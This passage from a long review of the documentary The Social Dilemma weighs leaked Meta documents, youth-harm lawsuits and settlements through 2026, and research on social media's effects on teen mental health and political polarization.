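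Harris is probably right about the rhetoric, but his answer rather confirms Farrell's complaint that audiences listen to a warning once a former executive repeats it. A campaign that gives other people a voice also reaches far fewer people than a Netflix film. By November 2021 the filmmakers had moved towards their critics' position. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), the notes to a podcast with Orlowski and the producer Larissa Rhodes, the two would now add a more diverse group of researchers, activists and people whom social media had directly harmed.

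### What the companies wrote down

An insider's memory can be checked against company documents. Harris's figure of 64 percent for joins to extremist groups comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in May 2020. A company researcher had looked at political groups in Germany, and the presentation concluded, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem." This is good evidence for DiResta's account in the film of how Facebook steered people towards Pizzagate groups, although it describes the system as it was in 2016.

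Many more documents came out a year after the film, when Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, gave thousands of pages of internal research she had copied to the *Journal*, Congress and the US financial regulator. One Instagram slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems more of the teenagers surveyed said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The figure also came from asking girls what they thought Instagram did to them, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

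Haugen's papers are more damaging on Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which the company had cited against the film as proof that it would accept people spending less time on Facebook. Its staff found that the new formula, which gave extra weight to comments and reshares, rewarded outrage. European political parties told the company that the change was pushing them towards more negative messages. When employees proposed a fix, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply it widely if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the formula counted.

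Lawsuits have made more internal documents public. In a filing made public in November 2025, American school districts quoted a Meta researcher who called Instagram "a drug" and joked that she and her colleagues were "pushers". The districts also accused the company of suppressing unfavourable results from a deactivation experiment, a study that asks or pays some users to leave a platform and compares them with users who stay. Meta said the plaintiffs had chosen misleading quotations. At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, jurors saw an internal document stating that the company had to attract teenagers as "tweens" to win them over.

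The documents support what the insiders say about their own work. The companies set targets for engagement, the software met them in troubling ways, and some employees noticed and objected. The documents fit less well with the film's reassurance that nobody meant any harm. Harris told Kantrowitz that "no one knew" these decisions would lead to harm. That may be true of the people who designed the first feeds, but by 2016 Facebook had a presentation about one such harm. A researcher's joke about pushers shows what she thought of her product, but it isn't evidence that the product made a generation depressed.

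### The lawsuits

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether platforms had injured a user by design. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury blamed Meta and YouTube for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood, and made Meta responsible for 70 percent of the damages. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (ABC News, 2026).

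A second Los Angeles trial ended before a jury was chosen. The two teenage plaintiffs said they began using YouTube as early as age three and the other defendants' platforms around nine, and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that TikTok, YouTube and then Meta settled with both. Snap, the last defendant, settled with them on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

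The largest case ended in August, in the second week of a federal trial. Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children and misled the public about the risks. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will owe another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections. This condition appears to fit the film's picture of an industry in which no company can hold back unless its rivals do.

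Meta has also lost in New Mexico. In March a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, and in August a court added $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, which Meta says it will appeal. According to Claims Journal, that penalty concerns what Facebook told users about privacy and hate speech, so it has little bearing on mental health.

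Thousands of suits by individuals, school districts and others are still pending. The Los Angeles verdict bears most directly on the film's account of addictive design, but the jury decided only one woman's case, based on evidence about her life. Settlements are even weaker evidence of what caused the harm, because a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing.

### Advice over the credits

The film has a good deal less to say about solutions. Much of its practical advice arrives while the credits roll, when the interviewees recommend that viewers:

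- turn off notifications and delete apps that waste their time
- never accept a recommended video, and install browser extensions that remove recommendations
- use a search engine that collects less data
- follow people they disagree with, and check a story before sharing it
- keep devices out of the bedroom at night, and keep children off social media until high school

Jaron Lanier goes further and urges anyone who can leave social media to do so. Several interviewees also ask for regulation and different financial incentives, and Toscano suggests taxing the data that companies collect. Zuboff wants to outlaw markets that trade in predictions of human behaviour, just as governments outlaw the trade in human organs.

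John Menick (2020), in *'The Social Dilemma' Offers Fake Solutions to Real Problems*, compares this segment to a blooper reel. He points out that viewers could already install extensions or delete Facebook, and that the film doesn't mention Europe's privacy laws and antitrust cases or user-owned platforms. The New Republic finds no political message beyond a brief mention of "regulation". It criticizes Orlowski for never asking whether profit-making companies should host most public debate, and quotes Lanier saying that he doesn't want to harm Google or Facebook.

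These critics are right about the film's emphasis, but they overlook Zuboff's proposed ban, which would end Facebook's business in its present form. The film spends a few moments on her proposal and then moves on to notifications. Farrell had predicted roughly this in March, when she wrote that the prodigal tech bro offers "reassurance, not revolution".

Belinda Barnet and Diana Bossio, media scholars at Swinburne University in Australia, write on the blog Inforrm that personal measures achieve little because Facebook can still record what users read, like and hover over, even if they tighten every privacy setting. Barnet and Bossio want Australia to adopt a privacy law like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

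Eyal makes the opposite complaint in Nir and Far, where he compares the filmmakers to a doctor who delivers a frightening diagnosis and withholds the medicine. He argues that telling people they are powerless teaches them not to try. His suggestions include waiting ten minutes before giving in to an urge to check Twitter, planning the day in blocks of time, and putting the home router on a timer that cuts the internet at 10 p.m. He bet that very few viewers would change anything after watching, but admitted that nobody could measure this. Barnet and Bossio mention news reports of large numbers of people taking breaks from social media, though such reports don't show how long the breaks lasted.

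Eyal's techniques may well help an adult who checks Twitter too often, but they do less for a teenager whose whole class uses Instagram. Harris told Wiblin that a student who deletes her account after seeing the film will miss out on homework discussions and her friends' social lives. He compared recommending browser extensions to telling people near a leaky nuclear plant to buy their own hazmat suits. Harris would like Congress to consider banning finely targeted advertising on the largest platforms and making them charge subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who can't pay. This is much more specific than anything he proposes in the film, which Wiblin thought left out solutions almost entirely.

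The filmmakers take Harris's side. In their FAQ for The Social Dilemma, they say that deleting an account will probably improve someone's life but "won't solve the systemic problem", and that solving it requires changes to how companies design technology and how governments regulate it. Their campaign offered discussion guides, a virtual tour, bonus clips for group screenings and, from October 2021, a free 40-minute version of the film. The Center for Humane Technology says more than 100 million people have seen the film and notes that Tim Cook alluded to its title when he presented Apple's new privacy features. This is evidence of the film's reach, but it doesn't show that the film changed a law or a product.

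The August settlement turned some of the advice from the credits into rules. According to the California Attorney General, the terms include default daily time limits for young users and an overnight block that only a parent can lift. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the court has approved the deal. These defaults don't depend on a teenager's willpower, which answers part of the objection to individual tips. But they leave the advertising business in place, and EPIC, an American privacy group, calls in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) for further action on the "abusive underlying data practices" it blames for the harm.

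## What studies show about mental health and polarization

### What Haidt's charts count

In the film, Jonathan Haidt presents charts of self-harm and suicide among American girls. According to the transcript from Scraps from the Loft, he says that the number admitted to hospital each year for harming themselves held steady until about 2010 or 2011, then rose by 62 percent among older teenagers and 189 percent among preteens. He says that suicide rose by 70 percent among girls aged 15 to 19, compared with the first decade of the century, and by 151 percent among preteens. He concludes that this "pattern points to social media".

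Critics have misreported these numbers. Richard Seymour, for example, gives 62 percent in Jacobin as the rise in depression and anxiety among older girls, and 75 percent as the rise in suicide.

The self-harm figures match those in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits for Nonfatal Self-inflicted Injuries Among Youth* (Mercado, Holland and colleagues, 2017), a study by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that estimated national rates from a sample of 66 hospitals. *Suicide Rates for Teens Aged 15–19 Years, by Sex* (Curtin, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2017) gives rates for the older girls, and a later CDC report covers the younger ones.

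| Girls' age | What the figures count | Earlier rate per 100,000 | Later rate per 100,000 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | Emergency visits for self-harm | 109.8 (2009) | 317.7 (2015) | 189% |
| 15–19 | Emergency visits for self-harm | 389.3 (2001) | 632.5 (2015) | 62% |
| 10–14 | Suicides | 0.9 (2009) | 2.0 (2019) | 122% |
| 15–19 | Suicides | 2.4 (2007) | 5.1 (2015) | 113% |

If these are Haidt's data, he was wrong to speak of hospital admissions, since a girl can visit an emergency department without being admitted. The baseline for the older girls is also unclear. The 62 percent increase fits the change since 2001, but Mercado and colleagues estimate that visits grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2008, which compounds to almost the same increase.

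The percentage increase was three times as large among preteens, but the absolute increase was slightly larger among older girls, at about 243 extra visits per 100,000 against 208. The suicide numbers are much smaller. Haidt says in the film that preteen rates were very low to begin with. The rise from 0.9 to 2.0 means about one more death a year for every 100,000 girls.

Haidt chose a fairly cautious baseline for suicide. Had he started from 2007, the low point, he could have said that the rate among older girls had doubled. (Had he started from 1990, when it was 3.7, he would have got 38 percent.)

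*The Girls Are Not Alright*, an article on Haidt's own site, After Babel, argues against the idea that girls simply became more willing to seek help. It reports that inpatient admissions for self-harm also rose, by 91 percent among girls aged 15 to 19 since 2007–09. Doctors presumably don't admit more patients just because stigma has declined. The increase also continued after the period covered by the film's data. *ER Admissions for Self-harm Have Increased Among 10- to 14-year-old Girls*, by the psychologist Jean Twenge, reports that emergency visits in that age group were five times higher in 2022 than in 2009. Twenge often writes with Haidt, but the rise itself doesn't depend on their explanation for it.

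### Why the timing can't settle it

The charts are much weaker as evidence about the cause. In the CDC data, self-harm visits started climbing in 2008 among older girls and 2009 among younger ones, before Instagram launched in October 2010. After Babel's *Suicide Rates Are up for Gen Z Across the Anglosphere* dates the rise in adolescent suicide from 2008. Haidt is less sure of the date in *The Anxious Generation*, an interview with Epstein, because a "weird dip in 2008" makes the starting point hard to identify. Many teenagers already used Facebook by then, so an early start doesn't rule out social media as a cause, but it fits badly with an explanation based on smartphones.

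Even if the timing matched better, it wouldn't identify a cause, because anything else that changed in those years would fit the charts equally well. In the review reposted by Portside, Pranav Malhotra cites the media scholar Sonia Livingstone, who suggests that economic inequality and climate change may also add to young people's anxiety. Seymour asks whether young people's lives had recently got worse, and whether social media merely magnifies existing trends.

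These are reasonable questions, though neither critic shows that the alternatives caused the rise. Boys lived through the same recession and climate, but their rate of self-harm visits stayed flat from 2001 to 2015. This favours a cause that affects girls more. Social media may be such a cause, but the charts can't establish that.

The changes were not limited to the United States. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) report that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, which counts against purely American explanations. But *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) cites critics who argue that international data don't fit Haidt's account.

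The American trend has since turned downward. The federal mental health agency SAMHSA (2025) found that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024. The share who attempted suicide fell from 3.6 to 2.7 percent. In 2025 the depression rate was about 15 percent, according to The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*.

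The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of Haidt, thinks these improvements are awkward for anyone who relied on the earlier rise. Ferguson (2026), in *New CDC Data Shows Remarkable Improvements in Youth Mental Health*, notes that screen use is still at historic highs. This weighs against any simple rule that more screen time means more depression. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and RAND's *Adolescent Depression Trend Reversed as Share Receiving Treatment Increased* (2026) reports that a larger share of depressed adolescents got treatment. The decline can't identify causes any better than the earlier rise could. Critics also complain that the new CDC figures are missing data, as Wise (2026) reports in *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*.

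### Polarization among people who were offline

The film's main statistic on polarization has a similar weakness. It comes from a 2014 Pew survey of 10,000 Americans that compared results with 1994, and Facebook did not exist for the first half of that period.

*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, combined several measures of polarization from surveys between 1996 and 2016. These included affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other side, rather than disagreement over policy. Polarization grew most among older Americans, who used the internet and social media least. Nearly every individual measure rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39.

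If Facebook were the main cause of polarization, young people should have polarized most. The finding makes it very hard to treat social media as the "one source" of the trouble, but it doesn't show that Facebook had no effect. Retired people might hear on cable television what began on Twitter, or something else could have polarized the old while social media polarized the young.

The same economists later compared twelve wealthy democracies in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024). Over four decades, affective polarization rose most in the United States and fell in six countries, including Germany and Australia. In the film, Joe Toscano lists both among the countries that are "imploding".

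Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar offer some support for the film in *The Hostile Audience* (2017). They used differences in state rules that affected the cost of installing broadband, and found that more broadband access increased hostility between parties. Their data come from 2004 and 2008, though, so the findings are more relevant to partisan websites than to ranked feeds.

### Potatoes and heavy users

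Population trends can't show whether the girls who harmed themselves were the ones using Instagram. Surveys of individuals come closer, but most are observational studies, which measure people without assigning them to conditions and so have difficulty separating cause from correlation.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski started the main dispute with *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), which used three surveys covering more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways and can find almost any result by choosing among them. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a very large number of the possible analyses and examined the full range of results. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but the association was only slightly more negative than that for regularly eating potatoes,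 and technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being between adolescents.

Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that such averages hide the effect they care about. Haidt and his research partner, Zachary Rausch, still argue this, saying that critics "blend" girls with boys, social media with other screens, and depression with vaguer measures of well-being. One of their examples is a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

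Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so these two correlations explain about 1.7 and 3.2 percent. Both shares are several times Orben and Przybylski's figure, but they still leave nearly all the differences between people unexplained.

Social media use can explain little of the overall variation in teenagers' mental health even if the heaviest users are much more likely to be depressed than the lightest. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Roughly a quarter of the girls were heavy users, and their risk was 2.65 times that of the girls in the lightest group.

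Haidt and Twenge are right that an average over all teenagers and all screens doesn't test their claim. But the doubled risk doesn't show whether depression or social media use came first. A girl may spend her evenings on Instagram because she is depressed, and the psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that the evidence supports this explanation.

Studies that follow the same people over several years can help show whether heavy social media use comes before depression or after it. Haidt and Rausch report that heavier use usually predicts later depression, and they dispute Odgers's reading of the three studies she cites. They also acknowledge that some research finds effects in both directions. Even a study that establishes the order can miss a third factor, such as bullying at school, that leads a girl to spend more time online before it makes her depressed.

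### A month without Facebook

Experiments deal with this problem by randomly selecting who quits. In the best-known deactivation experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 adult Facebook users through advertisements before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked how much money each user would want to stay off the site for four weeks, and about 61 percent would accept less than $102. They paid a random subset of this group to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest of the group.

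Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places. The researchers estimated this at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of therapies such as self-help or group training, a respectable result for an intervention whose only cost was the $102 payment.

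People who left also knew less about the news. An index of their political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, and their views on policy moved closer together, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they disliked the other party. The film's warning of civil war depends more on that dislike than on disagreement about policy.

A much larger experiment before the 2020 election gave the film less support. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, working with Meta, studied about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and had some of them leave the platform for six weeks. Leaving had almost no effect on policy disagreement or dislike of the other party. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25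 accounted for the Instagram benefit, which is roughly what Haidt would predict, although these women were adults.

Many smaller trials have found larger effects. Haidt and Rausch rely on a 2025 meta-analysis by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues, which pooled 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants. Cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28.

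Ferguson's own meta-analysis of 27 studies, also from 2025, found an average benefit of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed longer breaks with breaks of a day or two, which can cause something like withdrawal. When other researchers separated the two, breaks of under a week made people feel worse and longer ones made them feel better. The withdrawal explanation is plausible, but people who divide up a dataset after seeing a disappointing average can often find a subgroup with a better result.

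The 0.19 figure may also be too high. Participants know whether they have given up social media, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. The trials average about 170 people each, and small trials are easier to publish when their results are striking. However, many of the trials studied young people, who may benefit more than the older users in Allcott's samples.

Haidt and Rausch argue that even such small effects matter across a population. They use a common well-being scale with a mean of 51, a standard deviation of 7 and a cut-off for probable depression of 41. About 7.7 percent of people score below that cut-off. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the meta-analysis's figure for well-being, the share would fall by about a third, to 5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but they assume that people near the bottom would improve as much as everyone else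 and that a gain measured after a few weeks would last.

### Changing the feed

People who quit Facebook lose their friends' photos and party invitations along with the recommendation algorithm. To test the algorithm's effect alone, researchers have to change what it shows people who still use the site.

Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users, with Meta's cooperation, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some of these users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the film's account of why companies rank posts. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization didn't measurably change.

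Two companion experiments also found no reduction in polarization. In one, the team removed reshared posts, which bears on Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that share buttons are the main source of harm. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The separate realities that Roger McNamee calls "2.7 billion *Truman Shows*" may therefore matter less than he thinks.

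Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a serious objection to the feed experiment in *Science* in 2024. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of them to reduce misinformation. For part of the study, the researchers were therefore comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that had unusually strong safeguards. Three months is also a short time to undo the effects of years of Facebook use, particularly during an election.

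Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension, which didn't require the company's permission. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, the 1,256 participants' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to three years of ordinary change in the United States. Nobody knows whether the shift would last, but the study is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect political hostility.

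For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed.

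This may explain some of Meta's null results, since Guess and colleagues studied only the effect of turning the algorithm off. It also supports Jaron Lanier's claim in the film that platforms slightly and gradually change what people think. The algorithm influenced users' opinions, but neither turning it on nor turning it off significantly changed affective polarization, which is hostility toward political opponents.

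### When everyone joins

All these experiments change the participants' phone use but not everyone else's. Harris told Wiblin that a student who quits social media on her own misses out. A trial could therefore find almost no benefit from quitting Instagram even if her whole class would be happier without it.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of such a trap among American college students in 2023. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but they were willing to pay to have most students on campus, themselves included, quit.

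In *Social media and mental health* (2022), Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied what happens when a whole group joins Facebook, which opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health got slightly worse after Facebook reached their campus, relative to students at colleges that didn't have it yet. This is some of the best evidence for the film's claim of harm, but it fits poorly with the film's explanation, because Facebook then had no ranked news feed or Like button. They suspect that students suffered from comparing themselves with one another.

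Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of the arrival of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found worse mental health afterwards, especially among young women. But fast internet brings much else besides social media. Haidt and Rausch now separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers today from the question of whether it caused the rise in mental illness in the 2010s, which is the only one Haidt's charts in the film address. They call this second question harder and argue only that a "yes" is highly plausible. Rausch told Fortune that they might be "somewhat wrong" about how much of the rise social media explains.

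| Kind of study | The film's claims about mental health | The film's claims about polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Population trends | Support the rise among girls, but cannot identify its cause | Weaken the claim that social media is the main cause |
| Surveys of individuals | Support a link between heavy use and depression, but leave its direction uncertain | Cannot tell whether platforms create partisans or attract them |
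| Deactivation experiments | Support a small average harm, mostly among adults and students | Found less policy disagreement in 2018 and almost no effect in 2020 |
| Feed-ranking experiments | Say little about depression | Support influence on opinions, with mixed results on hostility |
| Staged arrival of Facebook or broadband | Supports harm to whole groups, but cannot single out algorithms | Supports some effect of broadband on hostility |

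No experiment could test Tim Kendall's statement in the film that "these services are killing people." At the 2015 suicide rate, a year-long trial of 100,000 girls aged 15 to 19 would include about five suicides in total, far too few to compare girls who quit social media with those who stayed on it.
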